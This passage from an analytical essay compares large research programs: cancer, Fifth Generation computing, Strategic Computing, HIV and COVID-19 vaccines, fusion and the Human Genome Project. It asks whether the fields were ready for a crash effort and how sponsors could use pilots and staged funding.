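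The planned virus program also deserves some of the credit. In 1969, two National Cancer Institute virologists, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, had proposed that animals inherit cancer genes left in their cells by ancient viruses. Bishop and Varmus looked for such genes and found that the viruses had taken them from the animals. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) examines how the institute's planning shaped this work. So a program that was looking for vaccines helped produce the missing idea, which its managers had not planned for.

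Critics at the time worried that the cancer program would harm other sciences. One warned in The Cancer Letter that cancer research could not flourish "in the midst of a biological desert". Schmidt replied that basic research had gained money, at least within the National Cancer Institute's own programs, but this did not really address the concern about research outside them.

On balance, the defense is a persuasive argument for spending the money, but it also supports Spiegelman's point. If the Act's main achievement was to help build the basic science, then that science was not there in 1971, and a cure by 1976 was never likely. The program was premature, but it did a lot of good because much of the money went to researchers who were free to follow unexpected results. Nobody can say how much later the same discoveries would have come if funding had increased more gradually.

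### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and the country's computer companies set up an institute, ICOT, to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. These would reason about stored knowledge instead of mainly doing arithmetic and keeping records. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* describes the hope that a computer would work out what its user wanted and then do it, which would make most programming unnecessary. Automatic translation was another important aim.

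ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the project's main technical assumption, that the core of intelligent computing was logical deduction from a store of knowledge. ICOT's researchers chose logic programming as the way to do it. The programmer writes facts and rules, such as "Anna is Ben's mother" and "a parent's mother is a grandmother", and the computer deduces what follows. A computer can often try many deductions separately, so ICOT planned machines with many processors working in parallel.

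ICOT's managers were careful. They divided the project into three stages and planned each stage in detail only when the previous one ended, with a budget that depended on the results so far. They also built much of what they had planned. By 1992 they had parallel machines with about a thousand processors in total, an operating system and a programming language to run on them, and trial programs for legal reasoning and proving theorems. Some problems ran dozens or hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Bibel (1992) praised the enormous gains from parallel processing and the use of logic as a single framework for machines and software.

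A New York Times report of June 1992, which Watkins reproduces, was much less favorable. It described the Fifth Generation project as "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its goals and failing to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The newspaper's explanation was that the industry had moved in another direction since 1982, though it said one benefit was the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at 54 billion yen, or about $417 million.

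A change in the market can explain why nobody bought the machines, but not why they couldn't hold a conversation or translate well. ICOT's plan dealt with how fast a computer could deduce things, but the main obstacle was writing down the knowledge as rules. Nobody knew how to do this for the enormous amount of everyday knowledge that people use to understand a sentence.

Extra speed also helps little with deduction itself. Suppose ten rules could apply at each step of an argument. A computer that tries every possibility must examine 10 chains of one step, 100 of two steps and 10ⁿ of *n* steps. A machine a thousand times faster can therefore search only three steps further in the same time. Programmers can do much better by specifying which rules to try first, but then progress depends on choosing that order well, and ICOT had no general method for doing so.

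### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

The Japanese project alarmed Congress and helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win support for its own program. The program aimed for machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and reason. It cost almost exactly $1 billion from 1983 to 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was complete.

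Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the program as a pyramid. Better tools for researchers would lead to better chips, and better chips to faster parallel computers. Those computers would run AI software for vision, speech and written language, as well as expert systems, which imitate a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of rules. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would not fund a program presented this way, so he insisted on three military products with milestones: a robot scout vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy.

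The 1983 plan set exact requirements for the scout vehicle, which had to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers per hour.

| Requirement | Typical in 1983 | Needed for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| Rules applied per second | 50–100 | 7,000 |
| Computing speed for vision, in instructions per second | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion |

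These figures made the problem look like engineering, although no one had a program that could reliably understand an outdoor scene at any speed. Without one, no one could know how fast a computer it would need. DARPA's five-year program on image understanding, started in the 1970s, was still going in 1994. The managers got their dates by asking experts what they might achieve in five or ten years with enough money. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, thought the vision researchers' answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". When they objected, he settled for a schedule that they still considered too hard. An earlier draft of the plan had acknowledged that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody could schedule.

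Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box the size of a small truck. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometer of road in just under 18 minutes, slower than a person walks. Its software searched for the edges of the road, and shadows, low sun, patches of new asphalt and tracked-in dirt all caused errors. The engineers found they needed different programs for different conditions. One assumed the ground was flat, and another could handle hills but not curves. By November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometers per hour on a road and could steer around plastic trash cans. It had also crossed rough ground by a route it had planned itself, but its performance was still far below that in the 1983 plan. DARPA dropped the milestones that month and canceled the project the following spring.

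The milestones slowed the research. Demonstrations came every few months, so Martin Marietta's engineers chose whatever would pass the next one and had little time to test experimental software from universities. DARPA also signed most of the contracts for basic vision research months after it signed the contract for the vehicle that was supposed to use the results.

The rest of the program had mixed results. DARPA canceled the pilot's assistant, and its contractors never produced the general-purpose expert system the plan relied on. The Navy got two useful planning systems, and the work on speech and written language met or exceeded its goals. Roland and Shiman also credit the program with showing that computers with very many processors could work, and with supporting a service that let university researchers have their own chips made. A logistics program that came out of it reportedly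 saved the military enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay all the program's spending on AI.

Management was part of Strategic Computing's trouble. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 made things worse. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests instead that many of the goals were premature. The results in speech recognition and vision favor that explanation, because both had the same agency, leadership changes and budget crises, yet speech recognition met its targets and vision did not. Roland and Shiman conclude that central planning can connect components that engineers already have or can soon build, as in the Apollo spacecraft, but that Strategic Computing needed components that nobody had invented yet.

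Kahn's pyramid therefore listed the parts needed more than it showed how to reach the goal. Engineers could have met every target for chips, processors and rules per second and still built a vehicle that mistook a shadow for the edge of the road, because people were trying to write down by hand what a road looks like. Carnegie Mellon University, which had built its own test vehicle under the program, later found a better method in neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Strategic Computing's managers had discounted this approach, but it helped one of the university's later vehicles reach 62 miles per hour on a highway.

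By 1986, researchers already had a workable method for training small neural networks to learn from examples. But recognizing objects in general is much harder than highway driving, and neural networks did not clearly outperform other methods at it until 2012. The network that convinced most researchers learned from more than a million labeled photographs. Training it took about a week on two graphics processors, which together performed roughly thirty times as many operations per second as the highest figure in the 1983 plan. The planners would probably have missed their 1993 deadline even if they had pursued learning from the start.

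## Do the signs separate the successes from the failures?

The atomic bomb, the Moon landing, cancer and machine intelligence differ in so many ways that almost anything could explain why the first two programs succeeded and the others fell short. The efforts to develop vaccines against HIV and COVID-19 make a fairer comparison. Researchers still have no HIV vaccine after more than forty years of work, but they had several COVID-19 vaccines within a year. Many of the same institutions worked on both. The US government's Vaccine Research Center, founded in the late 1990s mainly to work on HIV, helped design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, and clinics that had been testing HIV vaccines helped test it.

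### Four decades of HIV vaccine trials

On April 23, 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and a way to grow the virus in bulk. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years" and expected a blood test to be widely available within about six months (statement reproduced in McGinnis, 1984).

Eleven months later, in March 1985, regulators licensed a blood test. The first human trial of a vaccine began in 1987, according to the review *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*, so Heckler's forecast was off by only about a year. But she had predicted that a vaccine would be ready for testing, not that it would work. In 1997 President Bill Clinton recalled Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing and set a national goal of developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years.

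| Trial | Began | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004, North America and Europe | 1998 | about 5,400 | No protection |
| VAX003, Thailand | 1999 | about 2,500 | No protection |
| RV144, Thailand | 2003 | 16,402 | 31% fewer infections |
| STEP, the Americas and Australia | 2004 | 3,000 | No protection, and more infections among some men |
| HVTN 702, South Africa | 2016 | 5,407 | No protection |
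| Imbokodo, southern Africa | 2017 | 2,636 | 25% fewer infections, which could easily be chance |
| Mosaico, the Americas and Europe | 2019 | 3,900 | No protection |

RV144 is the only trial in which a vaccine seemed to work. In it, 51 people who got the vaccine became infected, compared with 74 who got a placebo. *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine Development*, which compares four of these trials, gives a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning that a useless vaccine would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25. Researchers adapted the vaccine to the strains common in southern Africa and tested it in HVTN 702, where it failed.

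Most of these vaccines had looked promising in earlier tests. The first two went into large trials because they produced antibodies that could neutralize HIV, but those antibodies worked only against strains that laboratories had long grown in cell lines (*Exploring HIV Vaccine Progress in the Pre-Clinical and Clinical Setting*). The vaccine regimen behind Imbokodo and Mosaico had protected 67% of macaques (*HIV Vaccine Development at a Crossroads*). In STEP, the modified cold virus used to carry the vaccine apparently made HIV infection more likely in uncircumcised men who already had immunity to that virus (*Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines*).

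HIV is an unusually difficult target. It copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, so a vaccine has to stop it almost immediately. Its genes also differ by up to 15% within a subtype and up to 40% between subtypes, according to *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention*. And almost nobody's immune system clears the virus, so researchers had no successful response to copy. There was a hint of this problem in Heckler's announcement, because the new blood test detected antibodies against the virus in patients who were still dying.

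Researchers now understand much better that an HIV vaccine needs to teach the immune system to make broadly neutralizing antibodies before infection. These antibodies work against many strains, and some patients eventually make them, though too late to help them much. In trials reported in 2021, infusions of one such antibody prevented about 75% of infections with the strains most sensitive to it, but did little against the others. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) explains that one difficulty is the immune system's focus on the virus's most conspicuous parts, which vary freely and act as decoys. Pandey's *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study* reports that a recent candidate produced broadly neutralizing antibodies in about 44% of macaques. No vaccine of this kind has yet proved protective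 in a large trial.

However, doctors can prevent HIV with drugs. In a 2024 trial, none of the 2,134 women who received twice-yearly lenacapavir injections became infected. The field turned out to be ready for a preventive drug long before it was ready for a vaccine.

### What Operation Warp Speed bought

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Britain authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2, and the United States followed nine days later. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken about four years.

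Much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines was done before the pandemic. Research on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, had shown that antibodies against the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, could block infection. The spike changes shape when it meets a cell, and in 2017 a group including Barney Graham and Jason McLellan reported that two small changes to the MERS spike kept it in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown how to modify messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries a cell's instructions for making a protein, so that it provoked less inflammation. In 2018 American regulators had approved a drug that used tiny fat particles to carry a different kind of RNA into cells. Moderna settled its vaccine's design two days after the virus's genetic sequence came out.

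Most people who caught COVID-19 recovered, so the immune system could evidently defeat the virus. By May 2020 researchers had found that macaques resisted a second infection. Vaccine designers only had to find a safe way to induce the kind of immunity that infection already produced.

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, two months after the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine. The program soon had a budget of roughly $18 billion. It backed six vaccines of three types: mRNA, a harmless virus carrying the gene for the coronavirus's spike protein, and the spike protein itself. Manufacturers normally wait for trial results before they build factories and make doses in bulk. Operation Warp Speed paid for production while the trials were still running, accepting that the doses would be thrown away if a vaccine failed. Companies also overlapped the stages of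 their trials.

Pfizer's main vaccine trial produced results quickly because the virus was spreading fast. In less than four months, the trial's roughly 43,000 volunteers had 162 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. A larger budget can pay for more volunteers, but it can't increase the rate at which a disease spreads.

It is hard to say how much time Operation Warp Speed saved. Pfizer refused US development money and took a $1.95 billion advance order instead, so it might have finished on almost the same day without the program. Moderna relied much more on government support. The program missed its goal of 300 million doses by January 2021, when manufacturers had released only about 64 million, but they would have released far fewer without factories built in advance. Having several candidates also proved useful, because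 the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK fell about a year behind after a weak immune response in older people.

Neither money nor technology explains why COVID-19 vaccines succeeded and HIV vaccines did not. Funders spent more than $800 million a year on HIV vaccine research through most of the 2010s, so over a few decades HIV received a sum similar to Operation Warp Speed's. Johnson & Johnson used the same carrier, a modified cold virus called Ad26, in its COVID-19 vaccine and in the HIV vaccines tested in the Imbokodo and Mosaico trials. In 2021, regulators authorized the COVID-19 vaccine, which had an efficacy of about 66%, and the HIV vaccine in Imbokodo failed.

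The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because biology advanced for 36 years between the two launches, and the COVID-19 effort used methods that HIV researchers had developed. But HIV researchers also had those methods in 2020, along with the trial network and the carrier, and they still lacked a way to produce protective immunity.

### Was fusion unready or starved?

Fusion power is the case where it is hardest to tell whether too little knowledge or too little money explains the failure. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. A reactor has to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at around 100 million degrees Celsius, densely enough and long enough for the nuclei to keep fusing. The leading design since the late 1960s has been the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets.

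In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which set out five possible speeds for the program, called Logics. For each Logic, the plan gives a date for the first demonstration power plant and the cost of the whole program from 1978 until that plant would start up.

| Speed | Demonstration plant | Total cost (1978 dollars) |
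|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | No total given |
| II. Moderately expanding | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to the fourth speed, going faster was slightly cheaper, because the government would pay for the laboratories for fewer years. Only the fifth, which cost a third more to finish a few years sooner, looked like a crash program. The planners listed 21 elements that a plant would need, from plasma physics to maintenance, and scheduled four levels of test for most of them. They admitted that their dates depended on good results. For example, if disappointing data in 1979 made it sensible to wait, the plant planned for 1998 could slip to 2004.

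Congress adopted much the same goal in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The Act declared that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". But a year earlier, GAO, Congress's own auditor, had said in *Fusion* (1979) that scientists still needed to prove fusion's scientific and engineering feasibility. The Department of Energy, which would have received the money, had called an earlier version of the bill unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

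GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) reports that fusion received $466 million in 1983, 24% less than the Act envisioned. Even the Act's figure, $616 million, was worth less than $500 million in 1978 dollars, while ERDA's aggressive plan needed $715 million that year. Congress had therefore promised a plant on the aggressive plan's schedule with perhaps two-thirds of its budget, and then provided even less.

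Oil prices fell, and the Department of Energy (1985) dropped the goal of a working reactor by 2000, saying the need was now less urgent. Another official panel, FPAC (1990), judged the program technically ready for its next machines and proposed a demonstration plant by 2025. Its plan assumed that yearly spending would rise to $620 million by 1996, but Congress provided $244 million that year.

These budget figures come from *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean 2004). Stephen Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, and he argues that fusion was underfunded. The United States built none of the big machines planned to follow the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, and it shut that reactor down in 1997. Dean thinks a proposed successor would probably have achieved ignition, a self-sustaining reaction, by 2004. The government also finished a large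 machine of a rival design at Livermore, California, in 1986 and closed it without running a full experiment.

The Princeton reactor is also the best evidence on the other side, because the government did pay for it. GAO reported in 1983 that officials hoped the reactor would reach breakeven in 1986, producing as much fusion power as was used to heat the plasma. Its best result, in 1994, was about a quarter of breakeven. In the early 1980s researchers discovered that strong heating made tokamaks lose energy faster than they had hoped. In 1982 a German group found a partial remedy, a way of running the plasma with better insulation at its edge. The 1976 planners knew about neither the problem nor the remedy. With more money they would have met the problem sooner, in larger and more expensive machines, though they might also have found the remedy sooner.

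Fusion is still not a source of power in 2026. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to it, though far less than the lasers drew from the grid. Shankland (2026), who works for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, says in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that no other machine had passed that threshold by August. The company expected to start its own tokamak within months and had just raised another $1 billion. Its magnets use a class of superconductors not yet discovered in 1976. ITER, a much larger international tokamak in France, uses older superconductors. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that ITER's builders installed the seventh of nine sections in November, and puts the cost of the project at €22 billion.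 They plan to begin research in 2034.

Fusion in 1980 was probably ready for the next experimental machine, but its budget was too small to build one. A power plant by 2000 is much more doubtful, since it needed physics that researchers were still discovering and wall materials that nobody had tested under reactor conditions. Advocates can fairly say that nobody tried the plan, but that also means its dates are not evidence that the plan would have worked if funded.

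### The scores

The table below rates eight programs on the seven signs. Each score reflects what people knew at launch, so the bomb program gets no credit for implosion, and the cancer program gets none for the discovery of oncogenes.

| Program and launch | 1. Agreed test | 2. Working core | 3. Sufficient sub-problems | 4. Spending and results | 5. Independent routes | 6. Fast, trustworthy feedback | 7. Insiders | Goal reached? |
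|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancer cure, 1971 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
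| Strategic Computing's vehicle, 1983 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| HIV vaccine, 1984 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Fusion power plant, 1980 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No, but never funded as planned |

An agreed test of success does almost nothing to separate the successes from the failures, because every program had one except the Fifth Generation project, with its vague aim of intelligent computing. Everyone could tell, for example, whether a vaccine prevented HIV or a vehicle crossed 50 kilometers of open country. A sponsor probably shouldn't start without such a test, but having one is little evidence that the goal is near.

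The bomb program succeeded without a known relation between spending and results, since the engineers on the academy's committee had refused even to guess the cost. Apollo had a record of what rockets and engines cost to develop, which mainly made its budget more predictable.

Having independent routes separates the successes from the failures less well than the theory of rival attempts suggests. Cancer researchers had surgery, radiation, drugs, immunology and the search for viruses, and fusion researchers had several kinds of magnetic machine as well as lasers. Having many routes helps when at least one of them is likely to reach the goal. The six COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, all relied on the spike protein and would all have failed if it had been the wrong target. They were independent only in how they delivered it, which was the part still in doubt.

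Good feedback only partly separates the successes from the failures. It was excellent for Apollo's engines and terrible for HIV. But the bomb's builders had to wait years to learn whether their factories would work, and the computing programs had plenty of quick tests that mostly measured the wrong thing.

Only the working core, the list of sufficient sub-problems and the behavior of insiders get a full "yes" in every success and in no failure. These signs are probably not independent, and the core seems to come first. People who have seen the effect on a small scale can list what remains to be done much more reliably, and insiders who trust the list are more willing to commit their own money.

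It is also the easiest of the three to judge at the time. The list of sub-problems is unreliable, because planners who are missing an idea don't know the list is incomplete. The cancer virus program and Strategic Computing both had such lists, one drawn as a chart and the other as a pyramid. An official in 1984 could have written a complete-looking list for HIV: grow the virus, kill it or purify its proteins, and inject the result. Those steps had worked against polio and hepatitis B. To learn whether they would work again, the official could have asked if anyone had ever recovered from HIV.

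### How much eight cases can show

The pattern is encouraging but weak. Leaving fusion aside, suppose each sign were worthless and marked three of the seven finished programs at random. A given sign would then have a 1 in 35 chance of marking exactly the three successes. With seven independent signs, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (34/35)⁷, or about 18%. Three signs passing this test would be much stronger evidence if the signs were independent, but they are not.

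Three successes are also too few to show that a working core is necessary. Even if the bomb, Apollo and the COVID-19 vaccines were a random sample of successful programs, as many as 63% of successes could lack a core, at the usual 95% level of confidence. They are not a random sample, either. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they were dramatic, and the people who proposed the signs had these programs in mind. Sarewitz and Nelson built their rules around vaccines, and Levin and Maas drew on the bomb and the Moon landing, so finding the signs in those cases is partly circular. The COVID-19 vaccines are a better test because they came after almost all the proposals, though the final checklist did not exist in 2020.

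Hindsight affects the scores too, because anyone filling in the table today knows which programs worked. Several entries could reasonably change. In 1941 nobody had produced a chain reaction or measured how fast neutrons split uranium-235, so a strict judge might score the bomb's core only "partly". A generous judge could give the vaccine recipe for HIV a "yes" for sufficient sub-problems. Either change would make the separation between successes and failures imperfect. A fairer procedure would give specialists the documents from each launch with names and dates removed, though they would still recognize the famous programs.

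The signs would separate successes from failures less clearly if the comparison included less famous programs. The United States spent about $1 billion over 15 years on a nuclear-powered bomber. By 1956 engineers had run jet engines on the heat of a reactor on the ground, which looks like a working core. But they never found a way to protect the crew from radiation without making the aircraft impractically heavy, and Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, two months before he announced the goal of a Moon landing. Because a small-scale version can leave out the hard part of the problem, a working core is a useful sign only if it includes whatever is most likely to fail.

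The table leaves out programs that were never launched, because nobody knows how they would have turned out. Peter Hotez's group in Texas had a candidate vaccine against SARS by 2016 but could not find money to test it in people, because the disease had disappeared. That may have been a missed opportunity, since a tested SARS vaccine could have given researchers a head start in 2020.

### Whether anyone can forecast readiness

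Individual experts have expected advances much too early and much too late. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would control fusion within two decades. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had judged the atomic bomb well, told senators that an accurate missile with a range of 3,000 miles was impossible for many years to come, but the United States had intercontinental missiles ready for use in 1959. In the spring of 2020 the vaccine expert Paul Offit thought that 12 to 18 months was a ridiculously optimistic estimate for a COVID-19 vaccine, which ended up taking 11 months.

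Rutherford was too gloomy about atomic energy in 1933, before anyone had a core. His case contradicts the idea that experts are too hopeful when the core is missing and too gloomy when it exists. Rockets fit that idea, since German ones had already flown 200 miles by 1945, but anyone can choose examples that fit.

The proper test would be a record of readiness forecasts made before launch and scored afterward, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from other fields. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from political experts over about twenty years. On average, the experts barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue. Congressional auditors reported in 2006 that American weapons programs that began with mature technologies overran their development budgets by about 5%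 on average, compared with about 35% for the rest. This suggests that people can judge a device's maturity well enough to be useful, but it doesn't show that they can tell when a field is missing an idea.

Readiness is harder to score than most things because it is a claim about what would happen if someone spent the money. The forecast has to take the form "with this budget, the field will reach this goal by this date". If the budget never arrives, as with ERDA's plan, the forecast can't be tested.

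There are also too few programs. It would take about 37 forecasts to have a reasonable chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from someone tossing a coin, and the table contains only eight launches in almost eighty years. Smaller milestones are much more frequent, and some forecasts of them can already be checked, such as the hope of breakeven at Princeton in 1986. A funder could ask specialists for the probability of each milestone before paying for it, and within a decade would have enough results to know whose judgment to trust.

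## What can be done when readiness is uncertain?

Because forecasts of readiness are unreliable, a sponsor usually has to decide without knowing whether the field is ready. Besides launching the whole program or waiting, it can pay for a small test first, release the money in stages, or begin with tools that would be useful even if the main goal proved unreachable.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a crash program costs 10 and brings a benefit of 40 if the field is ready and nothing if it is not. If the chance of readiness is 30%, launching now is worth 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2 on average, which is better than doing nothing, even though the program will probably fail. Now suppose a pilot costing 1 would reveal whether the field is ready. The sponsor would launch only in the 30% of cases where it is, so running the pilot first is worth 0.3 × (40 − 10) − 1 = 8 on average.

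The pilot doesn't have to be very accurate. If it gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether or not the field is ready, the plan is worth 16*a* − 8. A pilot that is right 80% of the time makes the plan worth 4.8, and the plan is better than launching now as long as the pilot is right more than 62.5% of the time.

But a pilot takes time, and a later success may be worth less. If the delay cuts the benefit from 40 to 12, running the pilot first is worth 0.3 × (12 − 10) − 1 = −0.4, and the sponsor does better to launch without it. With these figures, a perfect pilot is worth waiting for only if the delay leaves at least half the benefit. A deadline can therefore justify a launch that would otherwise be careless, provided the program itself would finish in time.

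To avoid the delay, the sponsor can sometimes start the program and the pilot together, and cancel the program if the pilot goes badly. If the program has spent 3 of its budget of 10 by then, the expected value of this approach is 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 5.9.

| Choice | Value if delay costs nothing | Value if delay cuts the benefit to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Launch now | 2 | 2 |
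| Pilot first, then decide | 8 | −0.4 |
| Start both, cancel if the pilot fails | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The Army did something similar when it began acquiring land at Oak Ridge before Fermi's pile had worked, and so did Operation Warp Speed when it paid for doses before the trials had finished. The calculation assumes that the sponsor really will cancel the program. That is often difficult, because by then the program has staff, contractors and political supporters.

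### The staged start of the Human Genome Project

In 1985 Robert Sinsheimer, the chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, convened the first serious discussion of sequencing the human genome. Many biologists thought the idea was crazy or at best premature, according to *The Human Genome Project*, a 2003 account by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the project's leaders. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated it would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, a much later defense of the project in Issues in Science and Technology, grants that this would have been about right with 1985 technology.

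The quarrel over sequencing the human genome peaked in June 1986 at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Cook-Deegan describes the session in *The Human Genome Project*, a history of how the project won its funding. Walter Gilbert, co-inventor of a sequencing method, put the price at about $3 billion, or $1 for each base, the chemical letters of DNA. David Botstein, a geneticist, warned that biologists would become "indentured" to a mindless sequencing project, and the audience applauded. Many of them saw the project as a threat to their own grants. At another meeting the next month, Leroy Hood, a leading developer of sequencing machines, said that mass sequencing was premature and that the money should go into better technology first.

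The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, deliberately included skeptics such as Botstein on its genome committee. The committee's report, *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, all of it new money, so that other biologists would not lose their grants. It recommended starting immediately on mapping, which finds the positions of genes and other landmarks along the chromosomes, but delaying sequencing of the whole genome because it was still too slow and expensive. Meanwhile, it said, funders should support pilot projects to sequence about a million bases in a row, five to ten times the longest stretch anyone had managed, and favor work that could improve the scale or efficiency of the methods five- to tenfold. The committee advised against building a few large sequencing centers yet, partly because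 competition among smaller groups would show which of them deserved more money.

Cook-Deegan reports that this plan won over the skeptics on the committee, but not everyone outside it. In 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, was still urging colleagues to protest against "a waste of national resources".

The cost of sequencing supported the committee's position. Biologists had been able to read DNA since the 1970s, so the basic method worked, but early in the project it cost $3 to $5 a base, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At $4 a base, the entire $200 million a year would have paid for 50 million bases a year, and sequencing the genome's 3 billion bases would have taken 60 years. The Department of Energy, which ran the American effort with the NIH, says the first five-year plan, which took effect in October 1990, aimed to develop methods that cost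 $0.50 a base. By late 2002 the large centers were sequencing for less than $0.09 a base, or under $270 million for 3 billion bases.

The Human Genome Project practiced on smaller genomes, including those of yeast and a worm, before deciding whether to scale up. *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA* (1996), a press release from the National Human Genome Research Institute, announced a three-year, $60 million trial at six research centers, which would sequence about 3% of human DNA in the first two years. The full effort would follow if the centers could work quickly, accurately and cheaply enough. This was a gate, a decision point at which a program gets more money only if it has passed a test set beforehand.

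Competition then changed the schedule. In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former government scientist, announced that his new company, Celera, would sequence the genome in three years for $300 million, finishing four years before the public project. Celera planned to break the whole genome into random fragments and have computers reassemble them, while the public project mapped larger pieces first. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Francis Collins, who led the public effort, proposed increasing output tenfold within months. Less than 15% of the genome had been sequenced, and earlier attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. But the necessary software, automation and machines now existed. By January 2000 the 20 public centers were together sequencing 1,000 bases a second, which had been a day's output for one of the best laboratories in the mid-1980s.

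The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, in what officials called a tie. Celera had sequenced for nine months with 300 machines and combined its results with the public data (Weitzman's *The Celera paper* (2001)). The public project announced its completion in April 2003, more than two years early (NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003)). The committees that planned it in 1988 underestimated how fast the work would go, according to Burris, Cook-Deegan and Alberts (1998), two of whom had helped run one of those committees.

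*Managing "Big Science"* (Lambright, 2002) finds that the Human Genome Project adopted a "crash program style" only between 1998 and 2001. The crash program therefore began about ten years after the National Research Council's advice, once the technology was ready. It may have started a little late. The heads of some large centers had wanted a dramatic acceleration since the mid-1990s, and the race with Celera probably made the project finish sooner. But the machines that made the final sprint possible had only just entered production in 1999, so an earlier sprint would have relied on slower ones.

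The genome project was also an easy case for a staged start, because laboratories could already sequence DNA and the main uncertainty was how much it would cost. Managers could track the cost as it fell each year and decide when it was low enough. A field that is missing an idea has no comparable measure of its progress.

### The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative

The European Union's Human Brain Project started with its most ambitious goal, without a smaller working version to build on. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. When it launched in October 2013, the European Commission expected to commit about €1.19 billion over ten years, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). At the time, nobody could reproduce the behavior of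 even a roundworm by simulating its 302 neurons, although biologists had published a map of their connections in 1986.

Within a year, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left as a result, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. On July 7, 2014, 154 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter of protest. Three days later it had more than 500 signatures, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014). The signatories threatened to boycott the project, which they called "ill-suited to be the centrepiece of European neuroscience".

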